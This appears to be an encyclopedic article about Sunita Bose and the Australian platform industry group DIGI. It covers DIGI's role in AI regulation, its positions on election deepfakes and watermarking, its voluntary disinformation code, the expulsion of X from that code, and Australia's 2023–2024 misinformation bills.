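# Sunita Bose and DIGI on AI and platform regulation in Australia

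## Who is Sunita Bose, and whom does DIGI speak for?

Sunita Bose is an Australian policy advocate who was managing director of the Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI) for seven years, until the departure she announced for August 2026. DIGI is a non-profit association that represents large online platforms in Australia, including Google, Meta and TikTok. During her tenure, Australian governments proposed laws on artificial intelligence (AI), false information, harmful content and teenagers' use of social media, and DIGI argued the industry's side. Because DIGI also drafted some of the rules its members have to follow, it is more than a lobby group, which makes it harder to tell whose views Bose was giving when she spoke.

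### Bose's career

Before joining the technology industry, Bose spent seven years working on advocacy, fundraising and communications at Oxfam and UNICEF. In her last job there, she led the global communications strategy for Oxfam International's work on food security and climate change, according to a conference biography, Personal Democracy's *Sunita Bose*. She holds a Masters of Policy from the University of New South Wales.

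She then moved to San Francisco to work for Change.org, a website where anyone can start a petition. Her biography in Western Sydney University's *Advisory Board* says she set up its policy team and stayed for five years, rising to head of global policy. She was responsible for writing the site's terms of service, privacy policy and community guidelines, as well as its procedures for dealing with bullying, hate speech, defamation, fake news, copyright and child protection. Australian regulators would later demand similar work from DIGI's members, which were much larger companies.

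Bose drew two lessons from it in a mid-2022 interview, auDA's *Leaders of tech Q&A* (auDA administers Australia's .au internet addresses). She came to believe in the "democratising power" of an open internet. She had also worked to implement foreign laws "designed with only the largest companies in mind", and said that complying with such laws could be all-consuming for smaller organisations. At DIGI she spoke for Google and Meta, but also for small members, including Change.org, her old employer.

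Bose was DIGI's only member of staff when she took over around 2019, Curtis reported in *DIGI boss Sunita Bose exits role after seven years*, for the Australian news site Capital Brief. By 2023 DIGI had at least one other senior officer, Jennifer Duxbury, who directed its policy, regulatory affairs and research. Bose also sat on the Digital Experts Advisory Committee, through which DIGI worked with the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on plans to make Australia a leading digital economy.

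Bose announced in mid-2026 that she was leaving DIGI, about six months after Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect and before the government had brought its next large online safety law to Parliament. In her statement, she said she was proudest of her work on online safety, scams, misinformation and media literacy, and that she wanted "a new leadership challenge". Curtis named no successor and no new employer. Some biographies, such as the International Institute of Communications' *Sunita Bose*, still call her DIGI's managing director, but that is the post she said she was leaving, so it is unclear who runs DIGI now or what Bose does.

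### DIGI's members and how they agree

An early description of DIGI in an Australian policy library, APO's *Digital Industry Group Inc*, lists Google, Facebook, Twitter and eBay among the members. In the auDA interview in mid-2022, Bose named nine "founding members": Apple, eBay, Google, Linktree, Meta, TikTok, Twitter, Snap and Yahoo. She also named four associate members, Change.org, GoFundMe, ProductReview.com.au and the online marketplace Redbubble. A year later, in a submission to the government on a draft law about misinformation, DIGI (2023) listed the same founding members plus Spotify. Spotify's later addition suggests that "founding member" is a class of membership rather than a record of who started the association.

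Published information about DIGI's membership is less complete for 2026. Curtis gave a partial list, writing that the members "include" Apple, Google, Meta, Snapchat and TikTok. DIGI's homepage listed no members in March 2026.

DIGI includes only some of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Google and Meta are members, but Microsoft, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude) are not on the 2022 or 2023 lists. Curtis's list is incomplete, so any of the three could have joined since. Still, these lists give no reason to treat a DIGI statement as the view of the AI industry. The association developed around services that let the public post, search, buy and watch, and most of its known members still make their money from such services.

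DIGI's funding is harder to trace. Its homepage describes it as a not-for-profit but gives no accounts or scale of fees. Members usually fund trade associations, and DIGI's probably do too, but neither its homepage nor its 2023 submission discloses how much each company contributes or whether the largest pay the most. An outsider cannot tell from these sources how far DIGI depends on two or three firms.

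DIGI's only published rule for choosing issues is that it works on those "of shared interest to all founding members", and never on the interest of a single member. Read literally, this gives each founding member something close to a veto over the agenda. If Spotify has no stake in a question, for example, DIGI should leave it alone. Associate members' interests are not part of the test, and the rule does not cover how members settle a disagreement once DIGI has taken up an issue. By comparison, the Tech Council of Australia offers its members policy subcommittees and a vote on key positions, according to its *Our Members*.

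Because of DIGI's rule, its positions probably reflect what its members agree on. If DIGI says nothing about some point of AI policy, the members may not care about it, or they may care a great deal and disagree.

DIGI, which reporters and politicians sometimes confuse with the industry's other associations, speaks mainly for consumer-facing online platforms. The Tech Council represents technology firms of every size, along with their investors and advisers. The Australian Information Industry Association says it has represented companies across the wider digital sector since 1978.

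### Lobbyist, drafter and administrator

DIGI acts on policy in three ways, and the differences between them lie in who can enforce the result.

DIGI's most familiar activity is lobbying. It writes submissions to government inquiries, sends people to parliamentary hearings and commissions research to support its case. The 2023 submission is 38 pages long and makes 47 recommendations. Between December 2024 and June 2025, DIGI also filed submissions on scams, unfair trading practices and the use of data. In research commissioned by DIGI, the consultancy Oxford Economics estimated that free and low-cost digital services gave an Australian household $7,836 in benefits in 2025, beyond what the household paid for them. The figure supports an argument for caution in regulating such services, and DIGI published it as one of its showcase items.

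DIGI also drafts codes that a regulator can turn into law, and it administers a voluntary code on false information. If a code required platforms to give users a way to report harmful posts, platforms would have to comply once the regulator made it law, whereas a voluntary code would apply only to platforms that chose to sign it.

- If the companies write that rule themselves and promise to keep it, the arrangement is self-regulation. A platform that removes its reporting button breaks a promise but faces no legal penalty.
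- If industry associations draft the rule and a regulator registers it, the arrangement is co-regulation. The wording is still largely the industry's, but a platform that removes the button can now face a fine.
- If the industry offers no draft, or an inadequate one, the regulator can write the rule. That is an industry standard, and it binds companies whether or not they like the wording.

The voluntary code is the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation, which DIGI launched in February 2021 and which includes a commitment to let users report content. Its signatories only partly overlap with DIGI's members. Eight companies had signed by 2023, including Adobe and Microsoft, which were not founding members of DIGI. Half of the founding members (eBay, Linktree, Snap, Spotify and Yahoo) had not signed.

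The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) regulates communications and media services. According to DP-REG, the regulators' joint forum, ACMA's work on digital platforms covers disinformation and misinformation, payments for news, gambling and spam. ACMA oversees DIGI's voluntary code but has no power to enforce it. The eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), which regulates online safety, has much stronger powers over industry codes.

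The online safety codes are an example of how those powers are used. DIGI and four other associations, from telecommunications, consumer electronics and video games, drafted the codes to keep material such as pornography and extreme violence from children. The drafts had no force until eSafety was satisfied that they contained appropriate safeguards for the community. Medianet (2025) reported that the codes became enforceable once eSafety registered them, with fines of up to $49.5 million.

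Australia is now phasing out this kind of co-regulation in online safety. In November 2026 the Senate passed a digital duty of care, a law that requires platforms to protect users from harm and supersedes the industry codes, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The trade publication Telecompaper reported the law's passage through Parliament in *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. The law firm Mallesons had noted in *Digital duty of care* (2026) that the September draft would replace existing standards as well as codes. Unless the new law lets industry write new codes, DIGI will lose the part of its work in which its drafts gained legal force.

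### The conflict of interest

The case against letting DIGI draft rules begins with its members, the companies that must obey them. Those companies have a reason to want rules that are loose, cheap to follow and slow to arrive. DIGI answers to them, so it has the same reason, however sincere its staff are about safety. Drafting also happens before any public dispute over the text, so a weak first draft can shape everything that follows.

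Direct evidence that this has happened is harder to find than the argument itself. Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*, a chapter of a Senate committee report, records that many participants in an inquiry into young people's safety online had doubts about industry codes. These doubts are weak evidence about the motives of those who wrote the codes, because a code can also disappoint when the harm is hard to detect or the regulator is slow to act.

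Bose argued that rules written by outsiders do not work. She told auDA that laws should reflect "the experiences of those who build the technology", and that consultation and joint design would keep them useful as the technology changed. She described DIGI's job as arguing for measures that meet their goals and that companies can carry out. For example, DIGI's 2023 submission responded to a draft law that would have let ACMA demand records on how prevalent false content was on a platform. DIGI objected that a platform could measure this only by checking the truth of everything its users posted, which it called impossible, and proposed reports on trends instead.

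That objection may well be right, but it also spares DIGI's members a large expense. The main problem with relying on industry knowledge is that the people best able to say a duty is unworkable are the ones who would have to pay for it. A regulator can test such a claim if it has its own engineers or the power to demand internal data, but otherwise it mostly has to take the claim on trust.

So the conflict matters more for DIGI's voluntary code than for the codes that eSafety reviews. eSafety can refuse a draft and write a standard in its place, which gives the associations a strong reason to offer something acceptable. DIGI opens the voluntary code to public comment, as it did in 2022 and 2025, but if it rejects a critic's argument, no regulator has the power to overrule it.

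In 2023 the government wanted to give ACMA legal powers over misinformation, including the power to request an industry code and to make a standard. DIGI, which had written the existing code and represented most of the companies that had signed it, was now advising on when the regulator might replace it. DIGI supported stronger oversight by ACMA, but asked that ACMA be able to request a code only after finding systemic failures by the industry, not merely when the regulator thought a code "convenient". That condition can be defended as ordinary legal restraint on a regulator in a field that touches free speech, but it would also have kept DIGI's own code in place for longer.

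### Who said what

Duxbury, not Bose, signed that submission. Duxbury led DIGI's work on online safety and misinformation, including the development of the voluntary code, according to *Jenny Duxbury*, a profile published by the Age Assurance Technology Trial, a government-commissioned trial of age-checking technology. As managing director, Bose ran the organisation that filed the submission, so it is fair to hold her responsible for its general direction, but not to quote its wording as hers.

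Bose's own words appear mainly in interviews, press statements and testimony. Her testimony, given under questioning, is the strongest kind of evidence for what she argued in public. At a one-day Senate hearing in November 2024 on the ban for under-16s, for instance, she asked Parliament to wait for the results of the age-checking trial, which were due the following June. She said senators were being asked "to pass a bill this week without knowing how it will work", The Herald reported.

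Even in the auDA interview, Bose was speaking for her employer. She said that DIGI advocates for a "thriving Australian digitally-enabled economy", and the same phrase appears a year later in the letter that Duxbury signed and on the homepage in 2026, so it is DIGI's standard wording. Her remarks about Change.org and the burden on small organisations are a better guide to what she thought herself, because they come from her own working life.

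A DIGI submission likewise commits only the association, not its member companies. Google or TikTok may have wanted something stronger or weaker, or may have made a separate submission, and readers can't tell which from the association's agreed text.

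## What did DIGI ask for in Australia's debate on AI law and election deepfakes?

DIGI asked the Australian government to clarify and strengthen existing laws before writing new ones for AI, and to consider voluntary commitments that technology companies make internationally. Both requests come from one document, DIGI's written submission to a 2024 Senate inquiry. The government held two consultations of its own on AI law, in 2023 and 2024. No DIGI submission to either has been found, so its answers to several of the government's main questions are unknown.

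### The 2023 consultation

In June 2023 the government published a discussion paper called *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. Companies using AI already had to obey general laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and online safety. The industry department had also released eight voluntary AI ethics principles in 2019. The government asked what gaps remained and how to fill them.

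The government received 510 submissions and published 447 of them, according to the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). Industry groups mostly preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or an AI act like the European Union's. It is unclear whether DIGI made a submission in 2023, or what it said if it did, but it took the industry view a year later.

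Some regulators also wanted to start from existing law. In a joint submission, the four members of DP-REG (2023), including ACMA and eSafety, supported an approach that considered existing regulatory frameworks. They know those frameworks well, but they also have an interest in keeping them because their powers come from them.

In its interim response in January 2024, the government concluded that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harm from AI. Discrimination law, for example, may let a job applicant complain after a biased screening tool has rejected her, but it does not necessarily require anyone to test the tool first. The government said it would consider mandatory duties for those who develop or use high-risk AI, and would leave low-risk uses largely alone.

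### The mandatory guardrails

The government proposed those duties in September 2024 as ten guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. They would have applied to developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use. Companies would have had to test their systems before and after release, tell users and authorities how the systems worked, and take responsibility for managing the risks.

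The government proposed three ways to put the guardrails into law. A bank might use AI to decide who gets a loan, and a hospital might use it to read scans.

- Parliament could adapt existing laws field by field, so that the bank's duties went into finance law and the hospital's into health law.
- It could pass a framework law that set out the guardrails once, and amend the finance and health laws to fit.
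- It could pass a new AI act that covered the bank and the hospital alike.

The guardrails would have been binding under all three, so a company that preferred existing laws to an AI act could still have faced all the new duties.

The consultation was open for a month, until 4 October. By 17 October the government had published 275 submissions, as Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024), in *Taking responsibility*, noted for the law firm MinterEllison. DIGI may or may not have written one of them. Its position is unknown on how to define high risk, on how to divide duties between developers and deployers, and on whether general-purpose models should count as high-risk automatically. (A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks.)

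DIGI's members had different stakes in these questions. If every general-purpose model counted as high-risk, the new duties would fall first on companies that build such models, including Google and Meta. A marketplace such as eBay would have more reason to worry if the law put more of the burden on deployers. Some of the large developers told the government that they opposed treating general-purpose models as high-risk, partly because compliance would be burdensome, but nothing in the published record shows that DIGI took the same position.

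### DIGI's submission to the Senate inquiry

The Senate had set up its own inquiry into AI in March 2024, under the Labor senator Tony Sheldon. The committee heard witnesses on six days between May and September. Google and Meta sent executives, and the Tech Council and the Australian Information Industry Association also appeared. The final report's witness list includes neither DIGI nor Bose, so DIGI took part only in writing.

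DIGI's first argument was that regulation already covered many uses of AI. It urged the government to consider clarifying and strengthening that regulation before passing laws specific to AI, according to *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the Parliament of Australia's final report. This left room for an AI law later, but it could also become a reason to delay one if nobody set a deadline for reviewing existing laws.

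People with no stake in the technology industry made similar arguments. The Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, told the committee that discrimination law already applied to new technology. She wanted the government to use and adapt such laws, then legislate for any gaps that AI had opened. SBS, a public broadcaster, warned that a separate AI act could duplicate existing Australian rules.

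The government had answered much of this in its guardrails paper. Many laws assume that a human acted or made the decision, so it can be unclear whether a developer or a deployer is responsible for what an AI system does. A person harmed by a system may also be unable to get redress if nobody outside the company can see how it works. Amending existing laws could clarify who is responsible. Making redress possible probably requires a duty on companies to disclose information, which Parliament could put in an old law or a new one. The choice of statute matters less than whether companies have to do anything before someone is harmed, and DIGI's request to "strengthen" existing laws does not settle that.

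DIGI's second argument was for voluntary commitments. It said that rules for AI needed to be flexible, and that voluntary principles would allow a rapid, internationally coordinated approach. They would also help to ensure that Australia did not "lag behind or diverge from the approaches of its major trade partners", as Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on Democracy*, a chapter of the inquiry's interim report, quotes the submission. DIGI gave two examples:

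- At a White House summit in 2023, major technology companies made commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. One was to help consumers understand when they were dealing with an AI system or with content that AI had generated.
- In February 2024, 25 companies signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to deploy technology against harmful AI-generated content meant to deceive voters, such as faked recordings of candidates or false information about how to vote.

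Companies can agree on a promise faster than most parliaments can pass a law, and an international promise can cover users in many countries at once. But legislation can also be quick. South Korea banned election deepfakes in December 2023, two months before the companies signed the Tech Accord, and the ban was in place for its election the following April.

The appeal to trade partners does not clearly favour voluntary measures either. The European Union, one of the overseas models Australian policymakers look to most often, has a binding AI Act that came into force in August 2024. The committee later cited consistency with other countries as a reason for Australia to pass its own AI act. The Tech Accord's title limits it to elections in 2024, but Australia's next federal election was in 2025.

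### The dispute over election deepfakes

Deepfakes had already appeared in elections overseas. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to skip the state's primary. In Slovakia in September 2023, an audio clip seemed to capture a party leader discussing illicit election tactics with a journalist. The leader and the journalist both denied it was real, and it turned out to be synthetic.

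Australian electoral law covered only some election deepfakes. The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), which runs federal elections, could act against material that misled people about how to cast a vote, or political material that didn't name the person who authorised it. A fake video giving wrong voting instructions might break the law. But if a fake video showed a candidate announcing a policy she had never held, and carried the right authorisation, the AEC could do nothing and the candidate would have to go to court herself.

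The companies' main technical answer was watermarking, which embeds a signal in AI output so that it can later be recognised as AI-generated. Google told the committee it was committed to watermarking content from its AI products, and it also required election advertisers to disclose AI-generated material. Microsoft was "actively exploring" the method, and Amazon described its own technology as incomplete. Adobe promoted a related method called Content Credentials, which gives a picture or video an attached record of who made it and with what tools.

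Watermarking works best when the person making the content isn't trying to deceive anyone. A propagandist can use a tool that adds no watermark, or try to remove the mark. The Tech Council, which supported watermarking, warned that bad actors might also forge marks. Most watermarks are invisible, so viewers get no warning unless the platform checks for the mark and displays a label. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the committee that deepfakes did their damage because social media platforms put them in front of millions of people. If Walsh is right, DIGI's members have a large role in limiting the damage, even when someone else's software made the fake.

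The advocacy group Reset.Tech objected that platforms decided from minute to minute how to manage the risks of generative AI, but did not have to "show their workings" to regulators, and that nobody could force them to change their policies. It called for comprehensive regulation and suggested requiring AI companies to prevent the creation of deepfakes of parliamentary candidates. The Centre for the Public Square, part of the think tank Per Capita, cited DIGI's disinformation code as a voluntary scheme that had not worked.

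Reset.Tech's objection is strong, because a voluntary promise is hard to assess without information from the company that made it. Google's representative told the committee that it removes deepfakes "robustly and rapidly", but an outsider cannot tell how many it misses. A legal duty to report would help outsiders judge this, and it would not require the government to decide which political statements were true.

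In its October 2024 interim report, the committee accepted that voluntary measures were reducing some of the risk. But it was "unconvinced" that they would produce a sufficiently comprehensive and robust scheme for watermarking, or for the use of AI by candidates and parties. It favoured considering regulation that might build on South Korea's ban, which covered the 90 days before the election. South Korean authorities had found 388 pieces of AI-generated material that broke the rules.

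Even so, the committee's first recommendation was for voluntary codes on watermarking and credentials, to be in place by the next federal election. It thought there was too little time to design and pass a ban. A ban would have to leave room for parody and respect the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. It would also need an enforcer, and the electoral commissioner, Tom Rogers, did not want his agency, the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), to enforce it. He saw "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality" if his staff had to judge the truth of political claims. The committee asked the government to review mandatory codes and bans in time to legislate before the election after next.

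DIGI and the committee both supported voluntary measures for 2025, but DIGI presented them as a good way to govern a fast-changing technology, while the committee presented them as a stopgap. The committee also wanted the government to put the codes in place, which goes further than relying on an accord that companies write among themselves. Neither of the inquiry's reports quotes Bose on any of this.

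The Australian Government (2026) described the effects of AI on the 2025 election in its response to the inquiry. The Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce, a group of government agencies, found that AI had not interfered with the running of the election and was unlikely to have affected Australians' trust in the results. That is reassuring, given that the committee had thought attempts at AI disinformation were almost certain. But the finding does not cover how many deepfakes circulated or whether any changed votes. It is also weak evidence for voluntary commitments, because the election might have gone just as smoothly without them.

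The government did not name a watermarking code in its response. It published a guide for businesses on labelling AI-generated content, but only in December 2025, after that year's election. In 2024 it had introduced a bill to require a notice on electoral material altered with AI. By April 2026 it was waiting for a parliamentary committee to finish reviewing the 2025 election before considering changes to electoral law.

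### From an AI act to the National AI Plan

In its final report in November 2024, the Senate committee disagreed with DIGI on the main question. It recommended the third of the government's options, a dedicated law for high-risk AI across the whole economy. It rejected the first option, adapting existing laws, because it thought changing each law separately would leave gaps and inconsistencies. The committee acknowledged that an AI act might duplicate some existing rules, a concern SBS had raised, but thought the benefits outweighed this. Two senators from the opposition Coalition wrote a dissenting report.

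The committee also took a position on two questions where DIGI's view is unknown. It wanted the law to define high risk by general principles, with a list of examples that Parliament could add to, which the Tech Council had also supported. It also wanted general-purpose models on that list, partly because of how the companies had behaved. It complained that Meta, Google and Amazon had evaded its questions about the data they used to train their models. The committee rejected the objection that compliance would be a burden, saying that a firm rich enough to build such a model could afford to comply.

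The government has not passed such an act. In December 2025 it released a National AI Plan, under which established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with the risks of AI. It took the same position in its April 2026 response to the committee. It grouped the recommendations by theme without accepting or rejecting each one, but it did not commit to an AI act or mention the mandatory guardrails.

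Instead, the government is spending $29.8 million over four years on an AI Safety Institute, which will test the most capable models and advise ministers and regulators on whether the law is keeping up. The institute will not be a regulator, so if it reports that a model is dangerous, another body will have to act on the warning.

This outcome is close to DIGI's first request. The government is relying on existing laws and amending them where it sees a need. It amended the criminal code in 2024 to make clear that the offence of sharing sexual material without consent covers AI-generated images. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in largely automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. Companies cannot opt out of rules like these, as they could with voluntary commitments. In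 its April response, the government also committed to a new online safety law, the digital duty of care, which Parliament has since passed.

DIGI's second request had a more mixed result. The government says it wants international frameworks to align with Australian ones. It belongs to an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, and it publishes voluntary guidance for businesses. But in its response it mentioned neither of DIGI's examples, the White House commitments and the Tech Accord. Those were promises by companies, while the government's international work is mostly cooperation with other governments.

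None of this establishes that DIGI changed the government's mind. Financial firms, a public broadcaster and the Human Rights Commissioner had also asked the government to start from existing law, as had some of the largest AI developers, separately from DIGI. The government may also have thought that a broad new act would put investors off, since one aim of its plan is to make Australia a leading destination for AI investment.

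DIGI has since gained Microsoft, a member with a larger stake in AI policy. DIGI (2026) listed it alongside newer names such as Discord, Pinterest and Twitch in a June letter to the government about cultural policy. DIGI asked the government to preserve flexibility while "AI-enabled discovery tools" developed, and argued that rules designed for broadcasters do not suit services that show each user something different. It said that quotas for Australian content, or rules forcing services to display it prominently, would not be feasible. In 2024 DIGI had wanted the government to look first to existing laws, but it evidently does not want broadcasting rules applied to its members.

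## How does DIGI's disinformation code work, and what did DIGI want from the law meant to back it?

Companies that sign DIGI's disinformation code promise to act against harmful false content and to report each year on what they did, but nobody can fine them for breaking these promises. In 2023 and 2024 the government tried to back the code with legal powers. DIGI supported more oversight by ACMA but wanted enforceable rules for disinformation only, and it criticised the bill that followed. The government withdrew the bill in November 2024, so the code still has no legal backing.

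### What signatories promise

The code goes back to an inquiry into digital platforms by Australia's competition regulator, which warned in 2019 about the spread of false content. In December that year, the Coalition government asked the platforms to write a voluntary code and assigned ACMA to oversee it. While DIGI was drafting the code, ACMA called for it to cover misinformation as well as disinformation, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), whose media researchers have followed the code from the start. The version DIGI launched in February 2021 covers both.

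Every signatory makes two commitments, which DIGI summarised in its 2023 submission. The first is to publish and apply policies on false content, let users report posts that break those policies, and take steps to limit how far such posts spread. The second is to publish an annual report on its efforts. Five other commitments are optional and cover disinformation in advertising, bots and fake accounts, the sources of news, political advertising, and work with researchers. Twitch, a live-streaming service that joined in 2024, accepted all except the one on political advertising, because it does not carry political ads.

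The code covers false content only if it threatens harm. At first the threat had to be "serious and imminent". Critics thought this too strict, and after a review in 2022 DIGI changed it to "serious and credible". DIGI chose not to cover slow harms, such as a loss of trust in democratic institutions, because a platform can hardly foresee when many small falsehoods will add up to damage years later. However, it accepted that a build-up of misinformation could be an imminent threat to public health in a pandemic.

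None of the seven commitments is specific to AI. The code applies to deepfakes on the same terms as doctored photographs, and its definition of disinformation includes behaviour carried out "via automated systems", such as bots. More recently, DIGI's guidelines have encouraged signatories to report on AI. Google described a tool that helps users check where an image came from, and a YouTube rule requiring creators to disclose synthetic content made with AI. TikTok and Meta described new labels for AI-generated content, but ACMA noted in *Digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat misinformation and disinformation* (2024) that they gave no figures on how the labels performed.

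### What the annual reports reveal

ACMA has reported to the government on the code five times. In 2021 it approved of the code's aims but found enough flaws to ask for legal powers, including one to demand information from platforms. In 2023 it wrote that the companies' reports were "not working to provide transparency", according to InnovationAus' *Big Tech misinformation reports ‘not working’*. A year later it concluded that Australians "cannot be confident that platforms are delivering on code commitments".

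TikTok removed 28,511 videos in Australia under its misinformation policy in 2023, up from 15,702 in 2022. The rise could mean more false videos, better detection or stricter rules. TikTok gave separate figures for medical, election and "dangerous" misinformation for 2022 but not for 2023, when Australians voted in a referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, so readers cannot tell whether the referendum explains the rise. Google made its figures harder to interpret by combining YouTube's misinformation removals with those for spam and scams.

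DIGI has appointed an independent reviewer to check the reports before publication, and in 2024 the reviewer criticised one major signatory for still supplying only single-year figures. But Moonshot, a consultancy ACMA hired to test a draft set of common measures, concluded that verifying the companies' data from outside was essentially infeasible, which leaves outsiders dependent on what the companies choose to count.

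ACMA (2025) said in its fourth report that most signatories had made modest improvements and were adopting industry-wide standards for labelling AI content. In its fifth report, ACMA still found gaps in standard measures and in the comparability of Australian data, according to Telecompaper's *ACMA calls for more consistent reporting under Australian disinformation code*.

### The complaint against X

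Members of the public can complain to DIGI that a signatory has materially breached the code, but they can't complain about a particular post. A complaints subcommittee decides these complaints. UTS (2023) noted that its members are independent of both DIGI and the signatories. The subcommittee's strongest sanction is to expel a company from the code.

DIGI has expelled X, formerly Twitter, from the code. According to Reset Tech Australia's *Statement on removal of X's signatory status*, the advocacy group noticed in late September 2023, weeks before the Voice referendum, that X's users could no longer report political misinformation. It complained to DIGI on 5 October. The blog North Coast Voices reprinted the subcommittee's account of what followed. An X executive agreed to attend a meeting on 13 November, then withdrew less than two hours beforehand, citing ill health. X also promised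 documents that it never sent. The subcommittee expelled the company on 27 November, writing that no correction could now remedy the breach.

The subcommittee was evidently independent enough to act against a founding member of DIGI. But its decision came after the referendum and released X from the duty that X had broken. UTS (2024) pointed out that no rules on misinformation or disinformation then applied to X in Australia. X seems to have remained a member of DIGI, because Brookes still counted it as one in *‘Secretive and dishonest’ platforms cop a Senate spray*, at the time of a Senate hearing in October 2024.

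### DIGI's case for a narrower law

The government published a draft bill in June 2023 that would have let ACMA collect information from platforms, enforce industry codes and write standards where codes failed. DIGI made 47 recommendations in response that August. It supported letting ACMA collect information about both misinformation and disinformation, within limits, but wanted the codes and standards to cover only disinformation.

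DIGI argued that disinformation campaigns do more harm than misinformation and are easier to judge objectively. It contrasted foreign actors running a coordinated campaign during an election with citizens who challenge orthodox views on COVID-19 or climate change. Misinformation includes honest mistakes, and DIGI warned that enforceable rules on it would lead platforms to delete lawful posts. It preferred more funding for media literacy and fact-checking.

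The worry about deletion is reasonable, because a platform that risks a fine for leaving a post up but no penalty for taking it down has a reason to take it down. DIGI's claim about harm is weaker. A false message about polling hours can keep voters at home even if the person who forwarded it didn't mean to deceive anyone, and DIGI itself had accepted that misinformation could endanger public health. An enforceable rule could also require something other than deletion, such as a working button for reporting posts, which X had removed.

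DIGI also wanted a stricter test of harm. The draft bill covered content "reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm", which DIGI said would force platforms to make "crystal ball" assessments. It proposed deleting "contribute to" and defining serious harm as severe, wide-reaching and reasonably foreseeable. The Australian Human Rights Commission, which does not represent platforms, also thought the draft's wording too broad.

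The word "foreseeable" would probably have changed little, since people can usually foresee a harm that is reasonably likely. Deleting "contribute to" would have mattered more. Low turnout and disease outbreaks have many causes, so a platform could nearly always argue that posts on its service were not the only cause of the harm.

DIGI described the maximum fine as 10,000 penalty units (the units in which Australian law sets fines), then worth $2.75 million, or 2% of global turnover, whichever was greater. It wanted to cap fines at 10,000 units and reserve the maximum for systemic breaches of standards on disinformation. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the cap would have cut the maximum from $200 million to $2.75 million. DIGI again argued that high fines would encourage platforms to remove too much, including posts that contradicted the government. But reserving the maximum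 for systemic breaches would already have protected a platform that made a few bad decisions, and adding the cap might have made it cheaper for a very large company to pay the fine than to comply.

### Intent or behaviour?

Under the draft bill, false and harmful content counted as disinformation if the person who spread it, or caused it to spread, intended to deceive. DIGI objected that platforms cannot reliably judge intent. It proposed a test it considered more objective, based on whether the content spread through "deceptive, manipulative or bulk, aggressive behaviours", a phrase from its own code.

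A hypothetical example from the week before an election shows how the tests differ. A bot network spreads a clip in which a candidate's cloned voice says she has quit the race, and a voter who believes the clip shares it. Separately, a man posts a deepfake video of the candidate once, from his ordinary account, to deceive his followers. In this example, both fakes are harmful enough to come under either test.

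| Act | Draft bill's intent test | DIGI's behaviour test |
|---|---|---|
| The bot network spreads the cloned voice | Disinformation, if its operators mean to deceive | Disinformation |
| The voter believes the clip and shares it | Misinformation | Misinformation |
| The man posts one deepfake to deceive | Disinformation, though his intent may be hard to prove | Unclear |

DIGI's test works well for the bots, because a platform can see thousands of accounts posting the same clip without knowing who runs them. The voter has made an honest mistake and behaved like any other user. (A lawyer might still argue that the bots' operators "caused" her post, which would make it disinformation under the draft bill.)

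The man's video is harder to classify under DIGI's test. He posted once, with no bots and no false identity. DIGI wrote that its test would extend to "the use of artificial intelligence to deliberately deceive other users", which seems to describe him exactly. But that phrase appears in DIGI's explanation, not in the wording it proposed for the law. Applying it would also require platforms to judge whether he acted deliberately, and DIGI said they could not reliably make that kind of judgement.

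Without the extension, the result depends on what "deceptive" means. The word might cover posting a fake, or only tricks such as false accounts. If it covers only such tricks, the video is misinformation, and under DIGI's plan no code or standard could have required a platform to act on it. With the extension, the result would depend on the software he used, because the extension would not cover an equally convincing video that he had edited by hand.

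### The 2024 bill

The draft attracted 2,418 public submissions, and the government introduced a revised bill in September 2024. Fraser and Murphy (2024), in *Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024*, a briefing for members of Parliament, described its terms. Some of the changes matched DIGI's requests, though with so many critics it is hard to say who persuaded the government:

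- Content had to be "reasonably verifiable" as false, misleading or deceptive.
- Harm to the environment and harm to government institutions were no longer on the list of harms, and harm to the economy had to be imminent.
- Disinformation required either grounds to suspect an intent to deceive or "inauthentic behaviour", such as the misleading use of bots.

In the invented example, both the bot network and the man would have been spreading disinformation under the new bill. But removal could be required only for disinformation that involved inauthentic behaviour, so a code could probably have made platforms remove the network's posts but not his.

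The government rejected DIGI's larger requests. ACMA could still have enforced codes and standards on misinformation, and "contribute to" stayed in the harm test. A company that broke a standard could have faced a fine of 25,000 penalty units or 5% of its turnover, whichever was greater.

DIGI gave evidence to a Senate committee on 17 October. Brookes, quoting Duxbury, reported that DIGI warned the bill would make platforms the "sole arbiters of truth online" and encourage them to take a conservative approach to removing posts. No statement by Bose on the 2024 bill has been found.

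DIGI was right that platforms would have had to identify false content for themselves. But in 2023 it had asked the government to make it "exceedingly clear" that ACMA could not regulate individual posts, a limit that leaves platforms to judge them. DIGI's members were already doing so under their own policies, as the code requires, and the bill would have added a penalty for doing it badly.

Free-speech critics had more fundamental objections to the bill. Fraser and Murphy pointed out that experts disagree and change their minds, as many did during the pandemic, so it was unclear how anyone would decide what was false. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Nationals Senators Additional Comments* (2024), witnesses repeatedly called the definitions "vague", "broad" and "subjective". The Liberal senator Dave Sharma wrote in *Senator Sharma's Additional Comments* that "no bill like it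 should be introduced again".

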